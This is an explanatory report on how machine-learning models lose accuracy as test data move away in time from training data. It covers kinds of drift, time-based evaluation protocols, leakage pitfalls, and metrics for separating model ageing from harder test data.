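# How machine-learning models lose accuracy as test data move away in time from their training data

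## What temporal decay is and why it happens

A machine-learning model learns from data gathered up to some date and then makes predictions about later data. Temporal decay is the loss of accuracy, or of another score, as the time gap between the two grows. A much-used example comes from American high-school yearbooks. In *A Century of Portraits*, Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) collected 37,921 front-facing yearbook portraits of graduating students from 1905 to 2013. In *Wild-Time*, a benchmark for change over time, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to tell male from female students on portraits from before 1970 and tested it on later ones. It is right about 98% of the time on unseen portraits from before 1970 and about 80% of the time on later ones.

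Much had changed between the two sets of photographs. Ginosar and colleagues picked out the hairstyles most typical of each decade, from the finger waves of the 1930s to the "winged" flip of the 1960s and the long hair and Afros of the 1970s. Glasses and clothing changed too, although the suit remained the default for men. Other changes had little to do with how teenagers looked. Fewer than 10% of American 18-year-olds finished high school in the early 1900s, compared with almost 50% by the end of the 1960s, so the later portraits represent a much larger share of the population. The camera and scanner used also affect how each yearbook's photographs look. When Ginosar and colleagues trained a network to predict the year of a portrait, they kept training and test photographs from the same school at least ten years apart, so that it could not date a portrait by recognising the scan.

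In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) offer a plausible but unproven explanation of why these changes hurt a classifier. They trained several families of image models on the same portraits. The families best at exploiting small local details were the most accurate within the training period and lost the most accuracy after it. Holzinger and Colletti's explanation is that the details that best separate the sexes in one era are the first to stop doing so in the next. However, they did not isolate the individual cues, and the smallest models in some families decayed less than the larger ones, so size may account for part of the pattern.

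### The formal setting

Write x for an input (a portrait) and y for its label. Each date t has its own distribution Pₜ(x, y), which gives the probability of meeting a particular input together with a particular label at that date. Yao and colleagues describe training data and test data as two mixtures of these dated distributions:

P_train = Σₜ aₜ Pₜ  and  P_test = Σₜ bₜ Pₜ

The weights aₜ and bₜ are the shares of the training and test data, respectively, that come from date t, and each set of weights sums to one. In the yearbook test, aₜ is zero for the later years and bₜ is zero for the earlier ones. If Yao and colleagues had shuffled all the portraits and split them at random, the two sets of weights would have matched and the test would not have shown the difficulty. The in-distribution (ID) score is measured on held-out data from the training period, and the out-of-distribution (OOD)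 score on data from after it.

In this setting, Pₜ may be the same as the distribution a year earlier. A model loses accuracy over time only if the distribution changes, and how much it loses depends on which part of the distribution changes.

### Covariate, label and concept drift

Covariate drift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs, while the right label for any given input stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a business that makes predictions about its customers from socio-economic data while the make-up of its customer base shifts. The model may go wrong on kinds of customer that were rare in its training data, because it had few examples to learn from. Accuracy can also fall without any unfamiliar inputs if hard cases become more common. Suppose a lender's model is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 70% of self-employed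 ones. If the self-employed go from 10% to 50% of applicants, overall accuracy drops from 92.5% to 82.5%, even though the model's accuracy on each group is unchanged.

Label drift is a change in P(y), how often each label occurs. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, collected tweets by US politicians and trained models to predict the author's party. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. A classifier trained on the 2015 tweets learns that ratio as well as the vocabulary. If a tweet's wording is equally likely from either party, the classifier should estimate the chance of a Republican author at about two in three, but by 2020 the correct figure is about one in three. The ratio hardly matters for a tweet full of party slogans, because the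 wording already indicates the party.

Concept drift is a change in the label that a given input should receive. One of the *Wild-Time* tasks is to predict the subject category of an arXiv preprint from its title. Yao and colleagues note that "neural network attack" began as a computer-security phrase and gradually became more common in machine learning. A model trained on the older papers will keep classifying such titles as security, and it may do so confidently, since nothing about the title looks new. The *Dive into Deep Learning* chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which every cat becomes a "dog" overnight but the pictures stay the same, so no inspection of the pictures could reveal the change. Pure concept drift can therefore be detected only once new labels arrive, whereas covariate drift is visible in unlabelled data.

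The three kinds of drift are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. If P(y) changes while the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x|y), stays fixed, then P(y|x) has to change too, as the ambiguous tweet shows. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes label drift from concept drift by P(x|y), which stays fixed under pure label drift and changes under concept drift. Holzinger and Colletti point out that real data usually mix all three kinds. The classification can also depend on which features a model uses. If a yearbook classifier treats long hair as evidence for "female" and long hair then becomes more common among boys, this is concept drift for a model that relies on hair, because the link between input and label has changed. It is covariate drift for a model that uses the whole face, because the face is still enough to identify the label.

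*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution P(x, y). Webb and colleagues do too, and they call a change in P(y|x) "class drift". In this report, "concept drift" means only a change in P(y|x).

### The pace of change

Gradual drift builds up in small steps over many periods, as when card fraud changed while customers received chip cards one by one. An abrupt shift happens at one date, such as when a hospital adopts a new coding system. In seasonal change, earlier distributions return in a regular order. For example, a shop's recommendation model built in winter keeps recommending Santa hats long after Christmas.

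Webb and colleagues set no general limit on how long an abrupt shift may last, because a sensible limit depends on the application. A three-month change is gradual in daily data but a single jump in yearly data. A model's fit also does not always worsen with age. When data change with the seasons, a twelve-month-old model may suit today's data better than a six-month-old one.

### The scores

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It suits tasks like the yearbook one, where the labels are about equally common. When one label is much more common than the others, a model can score well by always predicting it, so researchers often use F1 instead. For a given class, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, recall is the share of actual members of the class that the model finds, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1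 is the average of the F1 scores for all classes.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Yao and colleagues use AUROC to evaluate predictions of death in hospital, where one outcome is much more common than the other. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, label drift alone doesn't change it, though accuracy and F1 may change.

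Because AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, it can miss a loss of calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 of the patients it gives a 20% risk will have the outcome. If deaths become half as common and the model still ranks patients equally well, its AUROC stays the same but it overstates low risks by roughly a factor of two, which matters to clinicians who act on the predicted risk rather than the ranking.

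Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Some studies report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss that language models minimise in training.

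### The two training dates of a fine-tuned model

Most text models are now trained in two rounds. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, it learns a particular task from a smaller set of examples, usually labelled. Each round has its own training cutoff, the date of its newest data, and either can become outdated. Luu and colleagues distinguish "language shift", which makes the pretrained model outdated whatever the task, from "task shift", a change in the relation between texts and labels, which makes the fine-tuning data outdated. They consider the two hard to separate.

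In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) varied the dates of the pretraining and fine-tuning data separately. They pretrained four language models of 1.5 billion parameters on web text with cutoffs in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then fine-tuned each model on each available training year of five dated tasks and tested it on every test year. A one-year gap between fine-tuning and test data lowered performance by 2.8 points on average. A one-year gap between pretraining and test data lowered it by 0.4 points, and fine-tuning on data from the test period did not remove that loss. The pretraining loss can accumulate because developers renew pretraining far less often than fine-tuning. Models of 20 million parameters showed no comparable pretraining effect.

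Further pretraining on recent text does little to make up for old labeled data. Luu and colleagues tested models on political tweets from 2020. A model fine-tuned on tweets from 2015 reached an F1 of 48.4 out of 100, and further pretraining on text from 2020 raised that to 50.8. Fine-tuning on tweets from 2020, with no extra pretraining, gave 78.0.

A test can also understate temporal decay if the underlying language model was pretrained on text written after the classifier's training cutoff. Holzinger and Colletti trained classifiers on arXiv papers with cutoffs from 2000 onwards, but built them on RoBERTa, a language model whose pretraining data run to 2019. A classifier with a nominal cutoff of 2005 therefore started from a model already trained on the vocabulary of the following decade. They give this as the reason scores on later papers fell so little, so the small decay on that task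 is weak evidence of robustness.

### Three claims about decay

Discussions of temporal decay often fail to separate three claims, each needing more evidence than the one before: that models score lower on later data, that their scores fall steadily as the time gap widens, and that the gap itself causes the fall.

Comparing an ID score with an OOD score is enough to show that a model does worse on later data. Scores are lower on later data in all six *Wild-Time* tasks, but Yao and colleagues chose datasets on which performance dropped substantially, so their benchmark cannot show how common such drops are. The drops are certainly not universal. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) scored two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, year by year on two dated benchmarks. For later years, both models were worse at predicting which papers a scientific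 article cites but better at answering questions about the news. The news questions stop in 2020, years before these models came out, so scores can trend with the date of the test data even when all the data predate the models' cutoffs.

Showing that accuracy falls steadily requires scores at several time gaps, because a single before-and-after comparison can't distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden drop. The yearbook classifiers don't decline steadily. Yao and colleagues found higher accuracy on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, although the later portraits are further in time from the training data. A distinction made by Webb and colleagues may help explain this. The magnitude of a drift is the distance between the distributions at its start and end, while its path length is the total movement in between. Fashion can change a lot and then partly revert, which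 gives a long path but a smaller magnitude. The accuracy a model loses should depend on the distance between the training and test distributions, which the number of elapsed years only approximates.

Causation is the hardest of the three to establish, because later test data may be more difficult. In the lending example, if a new model did no better than the old one on self-employed applicants, ageing would not explain the fall from 92.5% to 82.5%. With language models, the earlier scores may also have been too high. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write multi-step problems from dated mathematics and physics papers. Eight models scored on average 2.2 percentage points higher on problems from papers dated after their cutoffs than on earlier ones. When Zhang and colleagues instead blanked out words in the abstracts of 400 of these papers, the three models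 they tested lost between 0.7 and 2.3 points after the cutoff. Those losses are small, but both tests drew on the same source papers, so whether decay appeared depended on the question format. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to models recalling the wording of abstracts from training, which they cannot do for papers published after the cutoff.

To separate the effect of the time gap from the difficulty of the test year, researchers usually compare the old model with an aligned model, one trained on data from the same period as the test. Thomas and colleagues did this for web text by pretraining a separate small language model on each year of three large collections. Each model's excess loss over the aligned one grew smoothly with the gap between its training year and the test year, and grew faster when the test year came after the training year than when it came before. This is good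 evidence that the mismatch in dates does harm, but it doesn't establish what changed between the dates. The topics of all three collections changed most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the web archive they were drawn from, extended its coverage to pages within two links of the million most popular sites. Some of the measured drift may therefore come from changes in the crawler's coverage rather than in how people write.

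## Splitting data by time and scoring each pair of dates

A test of temporal decay uses dated examples to produce a score for each pair of training and test dates. The tester chooses which date to use for each example, divides the timeline into periods and holds out some data from each. They then train a model on one or more periods, score it on every later one, and repeat the run with several random seeds, which set the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Each of these choices can hide or exaggerate decay.

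### Choosing the date

Many records carry several dates. An Android app has the date its developer built it, the date it appeared in a shop and the date an archive collected it. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compares these dates for research on malware detection. Attackers can easily alter the build date, and Android development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. The build date is also misleading for old malware that returns to the shops years later. Archive dates can be a poor guide to when an app was published. For 430,000 apps published on Google Play from 2021 to 2023, the paper compares the publication date with the date someone first submitted the app to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the two dates scored between 0.13 and 0.23. Chow and colleagues recommend the publication date, which reproduces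 the mix of apps a virus scanner would have faced at the time. In other fields too, the right date is usually when a deployed model would have received the example.

Benchmarks do not always follow that rule. In *Wild-Time*, Yao and colleagues sort arXiv preprints by the date of their last update. A 2010 paper revised in 2018 therefore counts as new, which puts its old title in the test data. This probably makes the decay on that task look smaller than it is.

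Web text is prone to the same error, because a crawl date records when a crawler fetched a page, not when someone wrote it. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and tested which month's versions a language model predicted best. The RedPajama models' training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the models predicted versions from 2019 best. Cheng and colleagues attribute such mismatches to old pages in new crawls and to near-duplicates that deduplication misses.

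Even small date errors can put text on the wrong side of a cutoff. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of language models and Federal Reserve documents, had to correct 28 files of meeting minutes. The files carried the date of a conference call 3 to 66 days before the minutes came out, so some text entered training and test periods before it was public. An easy check is to compare two dates whose order is known. In *ReGKG-2025* (2026), a reconstruction of a news database, 2.9% of records have a web-archive capture earlier than their stated publication time. Some of those pages may have changed after capture, but many of the publication dates are probably wrong.

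### Cutting the timeline and holding out data

Each period must be long enough to hold enough test examples and short enough to show when scores change. Holzinger and Colletti split their yearbook portraits into single years, and some years have too few. On held-out portraits from 1905, each of their 21 models scores exactly 40%, 50%, 60% or 70%, which suggests that the test set for that year has only a few portraits.

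To protect patients' privacy, MIMIC-IV, the hospital database behind two of the *Wild-Time* tasks, gives admission dates only as three-year blocks, so the records from 2008 to 2019 yield four periods. Yao and colleagues train on the first two and test on the last two. With only two later scores, readers cannot tell whether performance declined steadily or dropped in a single month. The time between admissions is also uncertain, since one in the 2011–2013 block and one in the 2014–2016 block may be a day or almost six years apart.

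Within each training period, the tester sets aside a random share of the data for the in-distribution (ID) score. Holzinger and Colletti hold out 30%, and Yao and colleagues hold out 10% or 20%. All the data from after the cutoff can serve as test data, because the model hasn't trained on any of it.

Validation data, used to choose settings such as the decision threshold, must also come from before the cutoff. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) points out that choosing a version of the model by its score on the test period tunes the model to that period. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) reserves the last weeks of the training period for these choices. The newest data may not always make the best validation set, however. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular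 Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025), a redesigned time-ordered validation split and a random one led to models of similar quality, though results with the random split were less stable.

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured how much such shortcuts affect scores on 2,047 tabular datasets with a median of about 1,900 rows. Choosing between model configurations by their test scores raised AUROC by 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten seeds raised it by 0.045. The seed effect disappeared once datasets reached 5,000 rows. Rescaling the inputs with statistics from the whole dataset, a standard textbook error, changed AUROC by no more than 0.005. Roth treated these datasets as having no time order, so this last result may not hold when the inputs drift.

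Results also vary more across random seeds after the training cutoff than before it. On the *Wild-Time* task of predicting death in hospital, the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.6 AUROC points on held-out data from the training period and 9.0 points on later data. *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of tabular data, also reports a generally wider spread across seeds on time-based test sets. When the standard deviation is nine points, three seeds are too few to show that one method beats another by two or three points.

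### Training on one period or on all the data so far

When a model is trained on a single period, the time gap between its training and test data is well defined. If every period supplies the same number of training examples, two such models differ only in when their data come from, which makes this the better design for isolating the effect of the time gap. However, few people would deploy such a model, because it leaves out most of the available data and may score poorly for that reason alone.

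Cumulative training uses all the data up to the cutoff. Holzinger and Colletti chose it because a team that retrains regularly might do the same. But a model with a later cutoff then trains on more data as well as newer data. In the *Wild-Time* version of the yearbook portraits, a cumulative model with a cutoff of 1934 would learn from 1,051 portraits and one with a cutoff of 1969 from 14,156. If the later model does better on portraits from the 1980s, the cause may be the thirteenfold increase in data. The time gap is also harder to interpret, because it is measured from the newest training example and most of the others are much older.

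One compromise is to train each model on a sliding window with a fixed number of recent examples. Sample size then does not vary with the cutoff, and the training set still resembles one that a team might use.

### Eval-Fix and Eval-Stream

Yao and colleagues define two protocols. Eval-Fix uses one split date. The model trains on everything up to that date, and the tester scores it on each of the n later periods. If R(t) is the score on period t, the two summary figures are:

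Avg = (1/n) Σₜ R(t)  and  Worst = minₜ R(t)

Avg gives every period equal weight, however many examples it contains. Worst is the model's lowest score in any test period. It tends to fall as the number of test periods grows, and a small, noisy period can easily determine it.

Eval-Fix takes little compute, but its result depends heavily on the split date. Yao and colleagues tried splits that put between 40% and 80% of the timeline in training and kept the one with the largest difference between ID and OOD accuracy, so a typical split would show a smaller drop than they report. The exact date also needs to be clear, but for the satellite-image task they give the training years as 2002–2015 in the main text and 2002–2013 in an appendix, and their image counts match only 2002–2012.

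Eval-Stream imitates a team that updates its model regularly. The tester takes the model as it stands at each date i and scores it on the next K periods. With R(i, j) for the score of model i on period j, and T for the number of models:

Avg = (1/TK) Σᵢ Σⱼ R(i, j)  and  Worst = (1/T) Σᵢ minⱼ R(i, j),  where j runs from i+1 to i+K

K is ten years for the yearbook portraits, six for satellite images and arXiv titles, three for news headlines and a single three-year block for the hospital tasks, so an Eval-Stream average for portraits covers a much longer span than one for headlines. The last models have fewer than K later periods to be tested on, so the tester must either leave them out or average their scores over fewer periods.

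### The train-test matrix

The scores R(i, j) form the train-test matrix, with one row per training period and one column per test period. Eval-Fix uses part of one row, and Eval-Stream uses a band to the right of the diagonal. In the invented example below, each model is trained on one year of data, scores 90% on that year and loses exactly three percentage points for each year away from it, in either direction.

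| Trained on | Tested on 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Mean of later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 90 | 87 | 84 | 81 | 84.0 |
| 2019 | 87 | 90 | 87 | 84 | 85.5 |
| 2020 | 84 | 87 | 90 | 87 | 87.0 |
| 2021 | 81 | 84 | 87 | 90 | – |

The diagonal holds the ID scores, and the cells to its right hold scores on later data. Each row shows one model's scores as it ages, but the test data also change along the row, so a lower score could come from ageing or from a harder test year. A tester can separate the two by reading down a column, which compares models of different ages on the same test data.

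The losses in the table's last column can't be compared directly between models because they are averaged over different numbers of later years. All the models age at the same speed, yet the 2018 model appears to lose six points and the 2020 model only three, because the first average covers three later years and the second covers one. Holzinger and Colletti's results by cutoff have the same problem. Their convolutional networks lose 16.7 points with a cutoff of 1944, averaged over almost seventy later years, but gain 5.3 with a cutoff of 1978 and 6.4 with a cutoff of 2012, which leaves only 2013 for testing. The gains mean that the later portraits were easier than those from the cutoff year, and are not evidence that newer models age better.

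Averaging the scores along each diagonal gives a curve of score against time gap: F(g) = meanᵢ R(i, i+g), where g is the number of periods between training and test. Holzinger and Colletti plot this curve, which evens out the difficulty of individual test years but averages over different models at different gaps. Almost every model contributes to the one-year point, but only models with the earliest cutoffs can contribute to a gap of about a century, and under cumulative training those models have seen the fewest portraits. The 1905 models average between 44.7% and 50.7% on later years, no better than guessing. The curves therefore fall to chance at the widest gaps partly because the models tested there had hardly learned the task. To avoid this, a tester can use the same set of models at every gap, or at least report how many contribute to each point.

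### What random splits hide

A random split ignores dates, so the model trains on examples from the same months as its test data and from later months. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on malware detection. It tested two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on a dataset of 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. Published evaluations had mostly used random splits or ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data at random into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine.

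| Design of the test | DREBIN, F1 | MaMaDroid, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation over all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different dates | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015–2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of close variants. A random split nearly always puts some member of each family in the training data, but a deployed detector must handle families that did not exist when it was trained.

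Sample size may explain some of the difference, because the cross-validated models trained on nine-tenths of three years' data and the time-ordered ones on a single year. *TabReD* kept the sizes equal, and random splits still gave higher scores and changed the ranking of the methods, possibly because gradient-boosted decision trees exploited the leaked information. The inflation from random splits can be much smaller than in malware detection. Roth puts it at 0.023 AUROC on average for 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, and near zero where the data do not really drift. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (2024) found that leakage across time inflated AUROC most in 2009, a year of unexpected shock, so random splits can overstate accuracy most in the periods that are hardest to predict.

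A random split is still a useful contrast because it estimates how a model would perform if the data stopped changing. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) says that random and temporal splits "answer different questions".

Splitting data by time still gives misleading scores if the class mix is wrong. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share of malware to 90% in both training and test data, the time-ordered F1 scores became 0.94 and 0.96, and the decay seemed to vanish. The test data contained so few harmless apps that there were few false alarms, which raised precision. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore require that all training data precede all test data, that both classes in a test period come from the same dates, and that the share of malware match real use.

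### The luck of a single split date

Chow and colleagues found that these rules are not enough. Two malware datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, both satisfy the rules and overlap from 2014 to 2018, yet five detectors all scored higher on APIGraph. The datasets differ in the type of timestamp they use, the app stores their apps come from, and the number of antivirus engines that must flag an app before it counts as malware.

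The choice of training year mattered too. Chow and colleagues scored each detector with a measure from *TESSERACT* called area under time (AUT). For scores f₁ to f_N in N successive test periods, it is

AUT = (1/(N−1)) Σₖ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁)/2,  where k runs from 1 to N−1

AUT is close to a plain average, with half weight on the first and last periods. On the Transcendent dataset, DREBIN, trained on one year of data and tested on the next, had an AUT of 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80 for the four successive pairs of years. Another detector, MalScan, scored 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83. A researcher who tested only the last pair would have picked MalScan, which scored 0.10 to 0.33 lower than DREBIN on the other three. Chow and colleagues propose reporting the mean and standard deviation of AUT over several split dates. Of the 42 Android malware datasets they surveyed, only seven had been used with more than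 one time split.

AUT also doesn't show the shape of the decline. In Pendlebury and colleagues' test, a deep-learning detector had a higher AUT over 24 months than DREBIN (0.64 against 0.58), but DREBIN performed better for the first few months, so a team that retrains every quarter might reasonably prefer it.

### Leaks that a date split does not stop

Even when the cutoff date is placed correctly, information from the test period can leak into training. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found various kinds of leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 fields.

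The same patient, place or document may appear in both the training and the test data. Yao and colleagues treat each hospital admission as a separate record and draw the held-out share at random, so one patient's admissions can fall in both. If the model benefits from having seen a patient before, the ID score probably gains more than the OOD score, since fewer of those patients return years later, and this makes the decay look too large. For the satellite images, they started from a split that puts different locations in the training and test data. Exact or near copies cause a similar problem. When Roth placed copies of evaluation rows in the training data, AUROC rose by more than 0.07 in the most extreme settings. Decision trees, which memorise individual rows easily, gained the most.

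An input may also contain information from after the moment of prediction. *A taxonomy for detecting and preventing temporal data leakage* examines models that predict whether a software build will succeed. In its dataset of 175,706 builds, some inputs directly encode the outcome, and others can be measured only after the build has run. A model that uses these inputs can score well on every later period and still be useless, because they will be missing when the model has to make a prediction.

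### A checklist for judging a published test

- Which date orders the examples, and would a deployed model have received them on that date? Be wary of crawl, update and file dates.
- Do all training and validation examples come from before the first test example? For a fine-tuned model, this includes the text used in pretraining.
- Are records of the same person, place or document, including near copies, all on one side of the split?
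- Was every input available at the moment of prediction?
- Does each test period have a realistic mix of classes, all drawn from the same dates?
- How did the researchers choose the split date, and do they report others? A date chosen for its large drop gives an upper estimate.
- Do models with different cutoffs have equal amounts of training data? If not, newer data and more data are confounded.
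- Is there a score for each period, with the number of examples and the spread across seeds? A single average cannot show the shape of a decline.
- Do the averages under comparison cover the same time gaps?

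## Separating an ageing model from harder test data

A gap between the ID and OOD scores may mean that the model is out of date, or that the later data are harder for every model, including one trained on them. Retraining helps only in the first case. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) argue in *Tracking Adaptation Time* that researchers usually take the gap as a sign of poor adaptation and underestimate how much of it comes from harder data.

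The gap can also be smaller than the loss caused by ageing. When the later data are easier, an outdated model may score almost as well on them as on data from its own period, and only a comparison with a newer model shows the loss.

### Dividing a fall between age and difficulty

In the invented train-test matrix below, each model trains on one year of data, and all three have the same number of training examples. Scores are percentages.

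| Trained on | Tested on year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 90 | 84 | 76 |
| Year 2 | 85 | 88 | 81 |
| Year 3 | 79 | 83 | 85 |

The year 1 model scores 90% on its own year and 76% on year 3, a fall of 14 points. But the aligned model for year 3, which trained on data from that year, reaches only 85% there. With R(i, j) again standing for the score of model i on period j, the fall divides into two parts:

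R(1, 1) − R(1, 3) = [R(1, 1) − R(3, 3)] + [R(3, 3) − R(1, 3)]

14 = 5 + 9

Five of the 14 points lost by year 3 come from harder test data, because even a model with up-to-date training data scores five points lower in year 3 than the first model did in year 1. The other nine come from the first model's age, and a team could expect to recover them by retraining on year 3 data.

"Difficulty" here covers everything that lowers the aligned model's score, such as blurred images, wrong labels, ambiguous cases or a shortage of training data. It also depends on the kind of model, since a better one might score as well on year 3 as on year 1.

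In two text tasks tested by Luu and colleagues, the raw gap overstated the effect of ageing in one and understated it in the other. A news summariser trained on articles from 2009–2010 lost 7.4 points by 2015–2016 on a measure of word overlap with reference summaries, but an aligned model, trained on articles from the later period, beat it by only 2.8 points. A classifier of how news articles frame an issue lost just one point of F1 over the same years, but the aligned model scored 7.4 points higher.

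Test-set size matters more for this calculation than for a simple ID-OOD comparison, because a tester can score an old model on every example from a later year but the aligned model only on examples held out from its training. In Yao and colleagues' yearbook data, the held-out share for 2010–2013 is 125 portraits, or about 31 a year, so one extra mistake in a year lowers that year's aligned score by about three points. Scoring both models on the same held-out examples at least ensures that neither is tested on harder portraits than the other.

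### The temporal degradation score

Luu and colleagues compare scores within each column of the train-test matrix to get one number for how fast a task's models go out of date. Each model is trained on a single period, and the periods are roughly equal in size.

Their temporal degradation (TD) score starts from the difference between the aligned model and each other model on the same test period j:

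D(i, j) = [R(j, j) − R(i, j)] × sign(i − j)

The sign is +1 when the model is newer than the test data and −1 when it is older. Without it, losses would be positive on both sides of the test period and form a V when plotted against the training date. With it they form a rising line. In the invented matrix, the differences are:

| Trained on | D for test year 1 | Test year 2 | Test year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
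| Year 1 | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Year 2 | 5 | 0 | −4 |
| Year 3 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Slope of the fitted line | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

For each test period, the tester fits a straight line to D by least squares and takes the absolute value of its slope. The TD score is the average of these values, here (5.5 + 4.5 + 4.5) / 3 = 4.83 points a year.

The TD score counts misalignment in both directions, whether the model is older or newer than the test data. In the example, the slope is steepest for test year 1, where both of the other models are newer than the test data. That slope matters to a historian running a modern model on old documents, but a team running last year's model on today's documents needs the column for test year 3, where both of the other models are older. The two directions can also differ in real data. On web text, Thomas and colleagues found that losses grew faster when the test year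 came after the training year. In such a case, the TD score understates the decay of a deployed model.

Taking the absolute value can also make chance variation look like decay. Suppose a task has no temporal decay, and chance produces slopes of +0.3 and −0.3 for two test periods. Their average is zero, but the TD score is 0.3. A small TD score is therefore weak evidence of any decay unless the points also lie close to the line. Luu and colleagues report the correlation beside each score to show how closely the points fit. For their lowest score, 0.26 on restaurant reviews, the correlation was only 0.30.

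Using a slope also assumes that each additional period lowers accuracy by about the same amount. Luu and colleagues say that decay did follow a straight line in most of the tasks where they found it. If instead every misaligned model lost five points, whatever its distance from the test period, a test with two periods on either side would give a slope of 3 points per period. That slope would understate the loss at a gap of one period and, if extended to ten periods, greatly overstate it.

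The unit of time also needs checking. Luu and colleagues divided one set of scientific abstracts into 1980–1999, 2000–2004, 2005–2009 and 2010–2016 so that each period would hold a similar amount of data. One step can therefore span five to twenty years, and they warn that the choice of periods affects the scores. Tasks also can't be ranked by TD when one score is in F1 points and another is in perplexity.

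### Ratios to the aligned model

Iovine and colleagues divide where Luu and colleagues subtract. Their Temporal Transfer Ratio (TTR) is the share of the aligned model's accuracy that an older model keeps:

TTR(i, j) = R(i, j) / R(j, j)

For the year 1 model in year 3, this ratio is 76/85, so the model keeps 89.4% of the accuracy that was achievable with current data. Dividing by the model's own ID score instead would give 76/90, or 84.4%.

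The Temporal Adaptation Score (TAS) extends the ratio to the next n periods. It is the model's average score on those periods divided by the average score of the aligned models:

TAS(i) = Σₖ R(i, i+k) / Σₖ R(i+k, i+k),  where k runs from 1 to n

The year 1 model has a TAS of (84 + 76) / (88 + 85), or 92.5%. The year 2 model has a TAS of 81/85, or 95.3%, but that covers only one later year. Over the same one-year gap, the year 1 model scored slightly higher, at 84/88, or 95.5%.

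Ratios of accuracy are hard to interpret when guessing already earns a high score. If the invented task has two equally common classes, guessing would score 50%. In year 3, the year 1 model beats that by 26 points and the aligned model by 35, so the year 1 model has 89% of the aligned model's accuracy but only 74% of its lead over guessing. A model that had decayed to pure guessing would still have a TTR of 0.59. Subtracting the guessing score hardly matters for the *Wild-Time* satellite task, which has 62 categories, because guessing scores under 2%.

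When an old model scores higher than the aligned one, Iovine and colleagues cap the ratio at 1. This keeps the scale simple but hides a useful warning, since an aligned model that scores below an outdated one is probably a poor reference, perhaps because it had too little training data. Capping also biases the averages downward. A model whose true ratio is 1 might score 1.03 one year and 0.97 the next by chance. With the cap, its average is 0.985, which looks like slight decay.

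TAS compares each training method with its own aligned models, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a better model. Iovine and colleagues tested several methods on the satellite images. Two of them, plain fine-tuning and Synaptic Intelligence, update a model as each new year of data arrives. Synaptic Intelligence also limits changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data. Fine-tuning was more accurate on both the training year (32.5% against 30.8%) and later years (27.1% against 26.8%), but its TAS was lower (75.9% against 80.1%). Synaptic Intelligence came closer to its reference partly because that reference was weaker. Accuracy on later data, where the two methods are nearly equal, is a better basis for choosing between them. TAS is useful here only for estimating how much a newer model of the same kind would gain.

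### How long a model stays usable

The Stability Horizon turns the ratio into a length of time. Iovine and colleagues define it as the largest gap h at which the TTR is still at or above a chosen tolerance δ:

SH(i) = max { h ≥ 0 : TTR(i, i+h) ≥ δ }

The year 1 model has a TTR of 1 at a gap of zero, 0.955 after one year and 0.894 after two. Its horizon is zero at a tolerance of 0.96, one year at 0.95 or 0.90, and at least two years at 0.85, two years being the longest gap in the data. Because the same model has different horizons at different tolerances, a horizon means little unless its tolerance is also given.

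Iovine and colleagues give 0.9 as an example of a tolerance, meaning a 10% loss of accuracy. In their satellite test they set it at 0.6, which they describe as a balance between sensitivity and robustness to small fluctuations. With this tolerance, the fine-tuned models had an average horizon of 5.1 years. These models averaged only 32.5% accuracy on their own training years, so a model could still count as stable while classifying about one image in five correctly. Over the six years after training, the fine-tuned models' accuracy averaged 75.9% of the aligned models' accuracy, so a tolerance of 0.9 would probably have given much shorter horizons.

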